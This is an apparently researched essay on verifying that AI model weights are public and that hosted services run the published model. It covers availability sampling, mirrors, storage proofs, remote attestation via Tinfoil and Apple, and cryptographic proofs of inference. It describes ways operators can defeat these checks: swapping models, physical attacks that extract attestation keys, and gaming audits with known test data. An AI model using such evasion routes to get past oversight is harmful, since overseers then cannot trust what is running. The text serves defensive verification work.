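Ethereum has used availability sampling since 3 December 2025, when its Fusaka upgrade introduced a system called PeerDAS. Nixo and Havel write in *Fusaka* that an ordinary full node holds one eighth of the sampled data, and that any half of that data is enough to rebuild the rest. They put the probability of wrong or missing data between one in 10²⁰ and one in 10²⁴.

The security of the cryptography behind these figures is better established than that of the network. Wagner and Zapico (2025), in *Proving the Security of PeerDAS without the AGM*, replaced their earlier security proof with one that does not depend on the same idealised model. The network has to deliver the pieces even when some of its members are hostile. Feist, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Distributed Arrays*, wrote that this part still lacked security definitions, and proposed a design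 that is provably secure without an honest majority. Tran, Truong and Le (2026), in *TCDA*, calculate that this design would be too slow for 32 MiB blocks at the connection speed recommended for Ethereum. In their model, PeerDAS itself does not withstand an attacker who adds unlimited fake nodes. *Full DAS Sampling Analysis* found that such a network can cope when more than a third of its nodes fail to take part, but that a coordinated attack by 90% of them remains unsolved.

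Ethereum also handles far less data at a time than a model release would involve. The sampled data comes in "blobs" of 128 KiB. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum’s surprising usage drop suggests the network solved the wrong problem* describes upgrades that raised the limit to 21 blobs per block by January 2026. At that limit, with a new block every 12 seconds, Kimi K2 would fill every block for 28 days. Nodes have to keep the data for only 18 days, so the first part of the model could disappear before the last part arrived.

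### Mirrors are usually better for models

Blockchains use sampling because thousands of modest computers must each decide within seconds whether data is available, and none of them should have to store all of it. Model releases are much less frequent and have no such deadline, so a university or company can download one in an evening and keep a complete copy, called a mirror. Users can check the copy against the digest, so they don't have to trust the mirror's owner. A mirror also remains if the publisher deletes the original. Successful sampling shows only that people could rebuild the file, and somebody would still have to do it.

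Erasure coding could save some disk space. *Erasure Coding in Distributed Protocols*, a tutorial by Bammert, Barbaraci and colleagues (2026), compares it with keeping three full copies, which survive the loss of any two but take up three times the space. For Kimi K2, three copies need 1.66 TB. Ten hosts could instead hold 111 GB each, coded so that any five can restore the model, for a total of 1.1 TB. The model would survive the loss of any five hosts, but every user would have to find five that work and then decode the result. The half a terabyte or so of disk space saved costs very little compared with a machine that can run the model, so full mirrors seem the better choice for all but the largest releases.

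### Proving that somebody has the file

A dishonest auditor could copy the public digest and sign a statement without downloading the file. To prevent this, someone who already has the file can pick a random number and ask the auditor for the digest of that number followed by the entire file. The auditor can't compute this from the published digest without having the file.

This challenge has more efficient versions. In provable data possession, which Ateniese and colleagues introduced, the owner attaches a cryptographic tag to each block before uploading the file. A tester later names some random blocks, and the server replies with one short value computed from those blocks and their tags. As with plain sampling, a small gap can go unnoticed. Juels and Kaliski's proofs of retrievability add an erasure code. *Keyword-Based Delegable Proofs of Storage* (2017) explains that the server must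 then delete many pieces of the encoded file before any of the original becomes unrecoverable, and random challenges would very probably detect a loss that large.

*Dynamic proofs of retrievability with low server storage* (2020) describes a scheme in which a server that can't recover the whole file has a negligible chance of passing a single audit. In one variant, anyone can run the audit. The scheme needs only slightly more storage than the file itself, while the best earlier schemes its authors could find needed 2 to 10 times the file's size, which would be 1.1 to 5.5 TB for Kimi K2.

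However, none of these proofs establishes that the public can get the file. A developer could keep a model secret for years and pass every audit, because "retrievability" means that the server has enough data to restore the file, not that it will send the file to a stranger. Hall-Andersen and colleagues also point out that proofs of retrievability, unlike availability sampling, depend on the honesty of whoever encoded the file. That is a reasonable assumption for a customer storing its own backups, but not for a developer suspected of withholding. The proofs are better suited to mirrors. An archive could use one each month to show that it still has its copy of a model, without sending anyone 554 GB.

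### Logins, blocked countries and deleted files

Many hosts put conditions on downloads. Some login gates open automatically to anyone who accepts a licence, while others require the owner to approve each request. If the owner approves requests by hand, an auditor's successful download shows only that the owner approved that auditor. An automatic gate is less restrictive, but it still lets the host see who is asking and refuse particular people later. An auditor can test an automatic gate with a new account that has no connection to a known institution, and should report the result as "available with a login", not just "available".

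An auditor has to test for regional blocks from inside the countries concerned. The publisher, the host or the local government may have imposed a block, and the auditor may be unable to tell which. A rented server in the country isn't always a good substitute for a home connection, because hosts sometimes treat data centres differently. An unblocked mirror can restore access to the files, but the original page stays blocked. Audits can establish who can download which files, and from where, but whoever writes a rule that depends on a model being "public" has to decide how many of these restrictions to tolerate.

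Files can also disappear after the audit. *Dimensions of design space for data availability* suggests that sampling nodes keep requesting data for as long as it is supposed to stay online. The same approach would work for models. After one full download, an auditor could request 30 random blocks every day and check them against the Merkle root, if the host allows partial downloads. If the host has deleted the whole model, the first request fails. If 1% of the blocks are missing, the chance that all 30 requests succeed on a given day is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. The chance that all 300 requests succeed over ten days is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A single missing block would probably escape notice, so an occasional full download is still necessary.

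No test can show that the files will still be available next year. Mirrors under separate ownership make this more likely, and a law or contract could require that the files stay available.

### Testing whether the files are enough

A set of files can pass every test so far and still be useless. If the publisher encrypted the weights, for example, the file would still have a digest, download normally and match its Merkle root, but nobody could run the model without the key. Looking at the file might not reveal the encryption, since a publisher could leave the header readable and encrypt only the weights. The release might also lack the code for an unusual architecture, or the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbers the model takes as input.

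A tester can check the files by running the model. The tester copies only the downloaded files and publicly available software onto a clean machine with enough memory, disconnects it from the internet and follows the published instructions. If the machine stayed connected, the software could fetch a missing part from the developer, or send the inputs to the developer's server and return that server's answers. The tester then gives the model a fixed set of inputs and checks whether it produces the known reference outputs.

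Loading the files successfully is only part of this test. The PDE-OBS software checks the digests of the weights, and by default refuses files with missing weights or a structure that doesn't match the model. But Xu and colleagues call a successful load "necessary but insufficient" for reproducing an earlier score. When they recomputed 3,969 scores from their own saved models, 3,646 agreed with the old values to within about one part in 10,000. Another 314 differed by up to 1% and nine by more, for reasons the team has not established.

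If developers can't always reproduce their own numbers exactly, a sufficiency test has to allow some difference, and the tester should fix the tolerance in advance. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their 1% threshold after seeing the first results. A tiny rounding difference can change one word of a language model's answer, and everything after it may then differ too, so it is more reliable to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the next word at fixed points in fixed texts. A failed test also needs investigation before anyone blames the release, since the contributor who could not at first reproduce Kimi K2's results on vLLM had the real weights.

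The value of the test depends partly on who supplies the reference outputs. If the developer computes them from the published files, a match shows that the files are complete, but the developer's service may still run a different model, as Meta's entry on LMArena did. A tester could instead collect them from the service, using texts the developer did not choose, and a match would then be some evidence that the service runs the published model. But many services return only text, without the probabilities, and an operator who recognised the tester could use the published model for those requests and another for everyone else's.

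## How can secure hardware show that a server runs the published weights?

Secure hardware supports remote attestation, in which the server's processor reports what software the machine has loaded and signs the report with a key that the operator should be unable to access. Every customer's software can request this report from the processor before sending any data, which makes it much harder for the operator to treat testers differently from other customers. Tinfoil and Apple both use remote attestation in running services, but only Tinfoil ties it to weights that the public can download.

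### From the hardware key to the customer's decision

The chip maker gives each processor a secret signing key and issues a certificate for the matching public key. When a machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, and the result is called a measurement. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the signed report σ as

σ = Sign_sk(Hash(code), nonce)

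Here sk is the secret key, and the nonce is a random number the customer chooses for this request. Without the nonce, an operator could save a report from an honest start, change the software, and send the old report to later customers. The customer traces the key's certificate back to the chip maker, checks the signature and the nonce, and compares the measurement with the one the right software should produce.

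The report would prove little if the operator could change the machine's memory afterward, so attestation depends on isolation. An enclave is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from everything else on it, including the operator's administrative software. For language models, the enclave is usually a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. Intel and AMD both sell processors that can do this.

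Language models run mostly on GPUs, which have their own memory. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes two ways to extend an enclave to a GPU. The GPU can have its own isolation and attestation, as NVIDIA's H100 does, or the enclave can treat a GPU without those features as an extension of itself. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open-source prototype for Intel processors and H100s, explains that the processor and the GPU encrypt the data they exchange.

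On Tinfoil's servers, the software inside the enclave checks the attestation of every GPU during start-up and halts the start-up if a check fails. The software that the processor measures includes this checking code, so customers don't have to examine the GPU reports themselves. A model as large as Kimi K2 has to run on several GPUs at once, and the links between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave that problem out of their analysis.

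Tinfoil's customer software traces the report's certificates to AMD's root certificate, which is built into the software, and compares the measurement with the one in Sigstore's log. An operator could still try to forward a genuine report from an enclave while an ordinary server answered the customer. To prevent this, the enclave creates a key pair for encrypted connections and puts the public key in its report. The secret key never leaves the enclave's memory, and the customer's software sends data only to a server that uses the matching key, so the answers have to come through the enclave that the report describes.

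A request to Tinfoil's service goes first to a router, which runs in its own enclave and passes the request to the enclave running the requested model. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's enclave. The router's code contains a fixed list that links each model to a public repository, but the router accepts whichever release is latest. Tinfoil could therefore change a model's weights by publishing a new release, and a customer who checked only the router would get no warning. But the change would leave an entry in the public log, and anyone can query the router to see which release it is using.

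These checks add little time to each request. In tests of *OpenPcc* with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the extra work on each request came to less than a tenth of the GPU's computing time. Collecting and verifying an attestation takes longer, but customers can reuse the result, which reduces the added time to a few milliseconds per request.

### Why a start-up report misses the weights

The server reads the weights from disk only after it starts, so a basic attestation doesn't cover them. Two servers running the same software with different models would produce the same measurement.

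Tinfoil considered two simpler remedies. One was to build the weights into the start-up image, but then every model would need its own copy of the whole system. The other was to check a signature on the weights before loading them, but an operator who controls the disk could change the files between the check and the loading.

Modelwrap, which Tinfoil described in February 2026, includes the Merkle root of the correct weights in the measured software, along with the code that checks every block of weights against that root. The processor still signs its report before the machine has read any weights, but the report now shows that the machine is set up to reject every block that doesn't match.

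The tool starts from a specific commit on Hugging Face. It downloads the files, checks them against Hugging Face's checksums, arranges the folders in a standard layout, and writes everything to a read-only disk image. The image holds the model's settings and vocabulary as well as its weights, so editing the input template would also change the root hash.

The server's configuration file contains the root. The file's SHA-256 digest goes into the kernel command line, a short text that Linux reads as it starts, and the processor measures this text along with the kernel. Changing a single weight therefore changes the root, the configuration file, the command line and the measurement, so the measurement no longer matches the logged value.

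Once the machine is running, dm-verity returns an error instead of data for any block that doesn't match. The serving program needs no changes, so Tinfoil can use the ordinary version of vLLM. Android phones have protected their system files in the same way since 2013.

The disk could also contain false settings for the check, such as the wrong data size. Tinfoil's current version therefore ignores the format information stored on the disk. Its code fixes the hash function and block size and derives the other values from the attested configuration.

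Modelwrap adds most of its delay before the model answers anything. In Tinfoil's measurements, building an image took 5 seconds for a 549 MB Gemma model, 4 minutes 5 seconds for gpt-oss-120b (183 GB), and 13 minutes 25 seconds for Kimi K2 (554 GB). Loading a model from a fast drive takes about 80% longer with the check, if none of the data is already in the computer's memory. Kimi K2 would take about 3 minutes 20 seconds to load from a drive that reads 5 GB a second, instead of just under 2 minutes.

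Tinfoil expects a newer version of Linux to improve performance by roughly 35%. The penalty would fall from 80% to about 17% if that means 35% less time, or to about 33% if it means 35% more speed.

Once the weights are loaded into GPU memory, the model runs at full speed, and the disk check doesn't compare the weights with their root again until the next start. Until then, the guarantee depends on the enclave keeping intruders out and on the attested software not changing the weights.

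### Rebuilding the image from the public download

So far, the customer knows only that the server accepts weights with a certain root. To find out whether these are the published weights, an outsider has to compute the root independently:

1. Find the model's commit and root in Tinfoil's public records, and download the same commit from Hugging Face.
2. Run Modelwrap on the files. It works inside a container, a sealed package of programs with fixed versions, because another version of the disk-image tool might arrange the same files differently.
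3. Compare the resulting root with the one in the server's configuration file.
4. Rebuild the virtual machine from its source code, which according to Tinfoil gives identical bytes every time, and work out what a server with this configuration should report.
5. Compare that value with the one in the log and in the server's signed report.

An outsider with a machine as fast as the one Tinfoil used would need about an hour and a half to package Kimi K2, including the download at 1 Gbit/s. One person can do this for many customers if they trust the result. Tinfoil restricts connections to a model's enclave, so outsiders may not be able to reach it directly, but they can check the release files offline and query the router about the enclaves it has accepted.

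A match at every step identifies the software, but someone still has to check what it does. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, showed this with a small imitation of an Apple photo-processing service. They wrote two versions of the server program and entered both in a log. Both versions passed the same attestation check and returned identical pictures for all 27 test photographs, but one secretly kept about 48 KB per photograph, enough to reconstruct a 64 by 64 pixel version almost perfectly. Husain and Nguyen don't suggest that Apple does this.

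A model server's software could similarly load the published weights, pass every disk check, and then forward some requests to another model. It could also compress the weights while loading them, which some serving programs offer as an ordinary option. Attestation prevents the operator from making such a change while still reporting the old measurement, but people have to read the code and settings to find it. Tinfoil makes this possible by publishing the source code of all its security-critical components. Its router sends some data out of its enclave for billing, so a reader has to confirm that these messages contain only what Tinfoil says they do.

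### Why a private model passes the same check

The server goes through the same steps for a private model. The owner runs Tinfoil's tool on a local folder, and a digest of the folder's contents replaces the Hugging Face commit. The owner can also encrypt the image and give the key only to an enclave that has passed attestation, so that even Tinfoil can't read the weights.

An outsider can detect the difference only by trying to rebuild the image and finding nothing to download. Customer software meant to accept only public models would need further evidence, such as signed statements from several auditors who had downloaded the files and computed the same root. Tinfoil's documented check does not require such evidence.

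### Apple's servers: listed now, published later

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI tasks that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before sending a request, the device checks the attestations of a group of servers. According to Apple's 2024 announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, the device then encrypts the request so that only servers whose measured software appears in a public log can read it.

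Apple also promises to publish the software for researchers to inspect, within 90 days of logging it or by the release of the relevant software updates, whichever comes first. Devices can start sending data to a new version as soon as it is logged, so it may be in use for up to 90 days before researchers can see it. Devices check only whether the version is listed, so they would keep sending it data even if Apple missed the deadline.

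Apple calls its promise of publication "an enforceable guarantee", but the devices enforce only the listing of each version in the log. Others can notice if Apple fails to publish a version, because the log records which versions exist and when the 90 days run out, but by then people will have been using the software for three months. A stricter system would keep a version out of the log until outsiders had obtained a copy.

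Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download the programs in each release, and run them on a Mac. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who finds a way to run unattested code on its servers. But the programs come as machine code, and Apple provides source code for only some parts.

Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, point out that outsiders cannot rebuild the programs from source and compare the results. This seemed to matter in one case. The public source code checks the signature on an access token, but they found that Apple's servers accepted tokens with blanked-out signatures, so the check appeared to be switched off.

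Apple said in its 2024 announcement that code and "model assets" have the same protection against alteration on the server, but it promised to publish only the operating system, applications and other executable programs. Its research tools let people run "demonstration models", but Dittmar and colleagues note that the models behind the service are not openly accessible.

Apple has since expanded its security guide. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' documents, recorded a revised contents list with a chapter on "cloud-distributed assets", which can affect how a server behaves while it is running. The list doesn't make clear whether these assets include the weights, or whether a device can tell from the log which weights a server has loaded. This matters, as it does at Tinfoil, because a measurement taken at start-up covers files loaded later only if the measured software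 checks them against a fixed value.

Dittmar and colleagues had to study the answers from Apple's model to find out whether it had changed. They concluded that Apple used the same model from December 2025 to early March 2026, even though a new one had been announced in January. If a root for the weights had been logged, they could have looked this up.

In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some of the service would move to Google's data centres, running on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs. Devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved. Apple again uses the future tense for publication, writing that all binaries "will be published for public inspection".

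### The same hardware can keep weights secret

Much of the commercial interest in attestation comes from companies that want to keep their weights private. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that OPAQUE's Imran Siddique says "protects the model from the customer". Under the standard, a model's builder sends encrypted weights to a customer's machine, which can decrypt them only after proving that it meets the builder's conditions.

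*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The customer's machine asks a key broker, a server that holds the decryption key, for a single-use challenge. The machine returns an attestation that includes the challenge, the measurement of its software and a key for encrypting the reply. The broker checks that the certificates and signatures are valid, that the attestation is recent, and that the hardware's credentials have not been revoked. If these checks pass, it sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only this machine can read it.

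The standard is in developer preview. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up hardware evidence in a single ordinary program, and its 91 tests skip the GPU's cryptographic checks. Passing them shows that the program follows the rules, but a builder still has to test the actual machines.

NVIDIA has published a design that lets a company run a secret model on a customer's premises while keeping sole control of the weights. In NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, a change to the kernel, drivers or serving program alters the measurement, and the machine gets no keys until someone has approved the new version. Anthropic notes that the keyserver in such a system ultimately determines which machines count as trusted, and says it is exploring designs in which other parties run independent keyservers.

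These systems work because a customer of Tinfoil or Apple can withhold data from a server that fails the check, and a model's builder can withhold the decryption key. Withholding data or a key would not stop a developer from running its own unpublished model on its own machines, since the developer already has the weights and doesn't need customers' data. To prevent that, the chip itself would have to block unpublished weights from running.

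### What has to be trusted

All these checks depend on trusting the chip maker. Duddu and He explicitly assume that the parties trust it and accept any report signed with its key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that somebody must guarantee that the key has not leaked and that the hardware measures software correctly. Anyone with a leaked key can sign a report for any software.

The chip maker and the operator should preferably be different companies. *OpenPcc* criticises Apple's original design because Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that report what it is running. An operator that rents out AMD or Intel machines would need the chip maker's help, or a flaw in the chip, to forge a report. In its Google data centres, Apple requires at least two independent vendors to vouch for any component that could leak users' data, which makes it harder for one dishonest supplier to deceive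 users. But Husain and Nguyen note that this arrangement adds companies, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust.

Firmware is the built-in software that runs before the operating system. Some of it starts the virtual machine. Tinfoil uses a fixed version of this firmware and logs its measurement. Other firmware belongs to the processor and helps produce the measurements, so a fault there could make a false report look correct. Chip makers can issue updates for such faults, but customers then have to reject reports from machines that haven't installed them.

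Physical access is the most serious weakness in using attestation to check an operator. Researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat the attestation of current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the same work broke NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's enclave. Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't meant to withstand attacks that require physical access, and Intel (2025) wrote that the research did not change its position on such attacks. Pogorelec explains that customers can't detect the problem by checking more carefully, because a valid signature looks the same whether the key is still in the hardware or an attacker has extracted it.

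The vendors' exclusion is easier to accept when the aim is to protect a customer's data from hackers or other tenants of a data centre. But people who want to know which model an operator runs are checking the operator itself, which often has physical access to the servers. An operator with one stolen hardware key might be able to sign convincing reports for servers that have no enclave.

Attestation is still strong evidence that a server is not misconfigured and that its operator has not quietly swapped models to save money, because few operators who make such mistakes or swaps would have the skills or motive to attack their own processors. It is much weaker evidence when the operator is a government or large developer determined to hide a model.

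Apple's precautions suggest what physical security would require. The company photographs the components of its own servers in high resolution before sealing them, fits a tamper switch, and inspects the machines again when they arrive at the data centre. An outside observer monitors the process. For the machines at Google, Apple keeps a ledger of all the hardware that allows entries to be added but not removed. It also prevents its systems from directing a particular user's requests to a chosen server, so one compromised machine exposes only a small, random share of the traffic.

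Some of these measures would also help check which model is in use. If customers accepted reports only from machines on a public hardware ledger, a key stolen from any other chip would be useless. Independent inspectors could seal the listed machines, or a company unconnected with the operator could house them. Tinfoil's Modelwrap would work unchanged under this arrangement, but somebody would have to pay for the inspections and decide who was independent enough to do them.

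## Can an operator's claim be checked without trusting its hardware?

An operator can also prove by mathematics alone which weights produced an answer. It publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model on a customer's prompt. It returns the answer with a proof of inference, which shows that the committed weights give this answer to this prompt. The customer can check the proof on an ordinary computer. A stolen hardware key doesn't help a dishonest operator, because a false claim has only a negligible chance of passing the check, whatever machine produced it.

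Attestation takes much less computation than a proof of inference, but it describes a machine rather than a single answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) explains that a proof of inference shows that the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU carried it out. The proof also does not show what else the operator's machines are running. Proofs of inference are much less mature than attestation. FlashProve and Sable, both released in November 2026, are research prototypes.

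### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Suppose the matrix A holds a customer's data and B holds weights, and the operator returns a matrix C that it says is A times B. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The customer picks a random column of numbers r, say (1, 3), and computes:

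B·r = (5·1 + 6·3, 7·1 + 8·3) = (23, 31)

A·(B·r) = (1·23 + 2·31, 3·23 + 4·31) = (85, 193)

C·r = (19·1 + 22·3, 43·1 + 50·3) = (85, 193)

The last two results agree, as they must if C is correct. If the operator had sent 51 instead of 50, the last entry of C·r would have been 196. Choosing r = (1, 0) would miss this error, because it multiplies the wrong number by zero. But if the arithmetic uses a finite field with p elements and the customer picks each number in r at random from that field, a wrong C passes with a probability of at most 1/p. Sable's field has about 2.1 billion elements.

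The check, which Rūsiņš Freivalds devised in the 1970s, saves more work as the matrices grow. Multiplying two n by n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, and the check takes 3n². For n = 4,096, the check takes 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

However, the customer still needs every number in B and C. A model performs hundreds of such multiplications, each feeding into later ones, and the customer of a hosted model sees neither the weights nor the intermediate results.

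### What the sumcheck protocol adds

The sumcheck protocol lets a customer check a long sum without reading its terms. Every number in a matrix product is such a sum. For example, if a = (1, 2, 3, 4) is a row of data and b = (5, 6, 7, 8) is a column of weights, the operator claims that 1·5 + 2·6 + 3·7 + 4·8 = 70.

Two binary digits, x₁ and x₂, number the four positions as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The formulas a(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂ and b(x₁, x₂) = 5 + 2x₁ + x₂ give the right entry at each position. They also have values at points outside the list, such as x₁ = 3, and the protocol uses these extra points to catch errors.

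1. The operator adds up the products over x₂ only, leaving x₁ as a variable t, and sends the result, g₁(t) = 17 + 28t + 8t². The customer checks that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = 17 + 53 = 70.
2. The customer picks a random value for x₁, say 3, and computes g₁(3) = 173. The operator now has to justify 173.
3. The operator sends g₂(t) = 77 + 18t + t². The customer checks that g₂(0) + g₂(1) = 77 + 96 = 173.
4. The customer picks a random value for x₂, say 5, and computes g₂(5) = 192.
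5. The customer checks this against the formulas: a(3, 5) = 12, b(3, 5) = 16, and 12·16 = 192.

An operator who claimed 71 would have to send a false polynomial in step 1 to make the sum match the claim. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a random x₁ almost always leaves the operator with another false number to justify, and the last step exposes it. The operator has at most a 2/p chance of escaping detection in each round, and a sum of 4,096 terms needs only 12 rounds.

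At the end, the customer needs one value from the weights, b(3, 5), and one from the data, a(3, 5). This kind of commitment lets the operator prove b(3, 5) without sending the weights. The value a(3, 5) depends on this layer's input, which is the previous layer's output, so it becomes the next claim to check. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how a protocol called GKR repeats this backwards through the layers until it reaches the model's input, which the customer already has.

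Some steps in a model, such as the one that turns scores into probabilities, are not sums of products. Sable replaces these steps with tables of precomputed values and proves that every lookup agrees with the table. The operator derives each random number by hashing everything in the proof up to that point, so the customer doesn't have to be online to pick the numbers. Anyone can repeat the hashing later.

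### FlashProve

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives the example of a routing service that secretly substitutes another model to save money. The proofs are "zero-knowledge", meaning they reveal nothing about the weights, so a company that keeps its weights secret could use them too.

The test model, Llama 4 Maverick, has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token (a word or part of a word), and the work of proving grows with the smaller number. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the program needs one H100 GPU and about 290 GB of ordinary memory, from which it feeds the weights to the GPU a layer or so at a time. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes. A customer downloads the 6.5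 MB commitment once, then 18.78 MB of proof for a 1,024-token request. Checking the proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop would probably not be much slower.

The GPU proves about 110 tokens a second when it handles 24 requests together, so a full batch takes about 3 minutes 40 seconds. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives 17.41 tokens a second for a single request, or about a minute for 1,024 tokens. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that only one earlier system had proved answers from Maverick, and that it took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. If the hardware was comparable, FlashProve's batched rate is more than 5,000 times as fast.

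It still takes far too much GPU time to use on every answer. Pogorelec reports about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. According to Song, the baseline for ordinary inference is prefill, in which a model reads a finished text all at once. Writing a reply token by token usually takes more GPU time, so the ratio for a typical conversation may be lower.

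An operator could reduce the cost by proving only a random sample of its answers. Proving one in a hundred would add 72% to 94% to its GPU costs. If it used another model for 500 answers, the chance that none of them would be sampled is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. Customers, or someone acting for them, would have to choose the sample after the operator had answered, and count a refusal to prove an answer as a failure.

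### What a FlashProve proof covers

FlashProve converts the model to whole-number arithmetic before proving its computation, so the proof does not cover the floating-point computation that servers normally perform. GPUs round floating-point numbers after every step, which makes the result depend slightly on the order of the steps, and a proof needs a function with exactly one right answer. The conversion starts from a third party's 4-bit copy of Maverick, not from Meta's own files.

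Solberg (2026) compares the two systems in detail in *Sable*. Solberg developed Sable and so has an interest in the comparison, but credits FlashProve with smaller proofs, zero knowledge and a protocol whose security its team proved in the proof checker Lean. Solberg reports that FlashProve's whole-number version chose a different most likely token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the lower rate applied independently to each token of the model's own replies, only about one 100-token reply in 1,100 would be the same in both versions. Under a strict rule, an operator therefore has to serve the whole-number version, because it can't serve the ordinary model and prove its answers afterwards.

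By default, a proof covers only one token of the reply. It takes a text of up to 1,024 tokens and proves which token the model gives the highest probability of coming next. An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but a token can pass without being the most likely one. Suppose the operator substitutes a cheaper model that would choose a different token at one position in ten, and the customer picks positions at random after receiving the reply. One default proof would have a 10% chance of catching the substitution, and a 90% chance would take 22 proofs.

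Most chat services draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which makes replies more varied than always choosing the most likely token. FlashProve doesn't check this draw, so an operator could favour some plausible tokens over others. It also accepts replies that the operator has cut short.

The software may also have faults. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that its paper, Lean protocol and working code all describe the same system. The team wrote a second, slower verifier in Lean, and the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. The program that produces the proofs has no such formal backing. A bug there could leak information about the weights, but it shouldn't make a false claim pass, because whether a claim passes depends only on the verifier. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress".

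### From a commitment to a public model

A private model can pass all these checks, just as it can pass attestation, so someone has to check that the commitment matches the published files. Liang and colleagues rely on a trusted registrar, who receives the weights from the publisher and issues the commitment. If the model is published, anyone can do this, because anyone can download the weights.

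Sable was designed to allow this. An outsider downloads the published checkpoint and checks its digest against the public record. The outsider then runs Sable's published quantisation program to convert the weights to whole numbers, and computes the Merkle root of the converted weights. If this root equals the commitment in the operator's proofs, the answers covered by those proofs came from a whole-number copy of the public model. As with Tinfoil's roots, one person can do this check for many customers.

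The quantisation program must produce the same bytes on every computer. Solberg's program computes its tables in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, finds the entries that are very close to a rounding boundary, and recomputes those to 60 digits. The outsider also needs a second digest, which covers the tables and every other constant outside the weights. The operator must not supply either digest, because an operator who could choose the tables could change the model without changing its weights.

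FlashProve's commitment is harder to use this way because it includes random values that help hide the weights. Someone who downloads the checkpoint would also need those values to recompute the commitment. The operator of a public model could presumably reveal them, since its weights no longer need hiding.

A Sable proof also covers more of the reply than FlashProve's does: every generated token, the rule for when to stop, and any random draws. The customer sends a random number with the prompt, and Sable hashes it together with the prompt, the commitment and the settings to determine the draws. The operator can't choose the draws, but it could refuse to answer until a customer's number gave a result it liked, so customers would have to count refusals. They also have to see the whole input, including any instructions the operator adds before their prompt, because the proof applies only to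 that exact text.

Solberg tested Sable on models of about 30 billion weights. One workstation GPU took 92.5 seconds to prove the computation for a 4,096-token sequence with Qwen2.5-32B, a dense model that uses all its weights for every token. This cost 6.4 cents, or about $16 per million tokens. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens with Sable's own whole-number serving program. The proof was 134.8 MiB and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core.

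The whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit model at 86.3% of positions. On standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics, the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. These copies seem about as capable as the originals, but a customer would not get identical text from them. Whether such a copy should count as the published model is a separate question.

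### Why 19,000 proofs give away the weights

Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each one exposes a small part of the encoded weights. Sable stores them with a Reed-Solomon code, the kind of erasure code that availability sampling uses. A block of 2²³ weights becomes 2²⁴ coded numbers, any half of which are enough to restore the block. The coded numbers are in 2²² groups of four, and each proof opens 153 groups at random. After T proofs, the expected share of the groups that someone has seen is

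1 − e^(−153T / 2²²)

This reaches one half when T = 2²² × ln 2 / 153, or about 19,000. Anyone who collected that many proofs could recover every weight by solving linear equations. At the speed and size measured for Qwen2.5-32B, one GPU would produce that many proofs in 20 days, and they would take up about 2.7 TB. An operator that served a secret model with Sable would therefore end up publishing it, and Solberg recommends the current system only for open models.

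FlashProve's protection for secret weights also has a limit, which Solberg gives as 688,127 batches per commitment. With 24 requests in a batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the roughly 16 million that Pogorelec reports. After that many requests, an operator would have to make a new commitment, which would take another 39 minutes.

### Passing an audit with the right weights

Auditors could use such proofs to confirm that a running model is the one they tested. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes this as technically tractable and commercially useful. An auditor would test a committed model, and customers would later receive proofs that their answers came from that same model.

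Even if the weights are the same, the audit result may be misleading. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) studied schemes in which a company proves that a secret model is accurate or fair without revealing it. The researchers produced a model that scored over 99% on the audit's data and under 30% on new data of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly and the model was the same in both cases, but the company had known the test data in advance.

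Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The published procedures for some of the six are incomplete, but they call for public test data, which would make those schemes vulnerable. The solution is to use test data that is independent of the model and its training data. In practice, the company must commit to the model before it can learn what the test contains.

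Publishing the weights makes this problem easier. Luck and colleagues note that audits of open models can omit the hidden commitments and use proofs without zero knowledge, which take less computation. Anyone who doubts the result can also download the model and test it on new data, without asking the company for permission or a proof.

### Proving a sample of the computation

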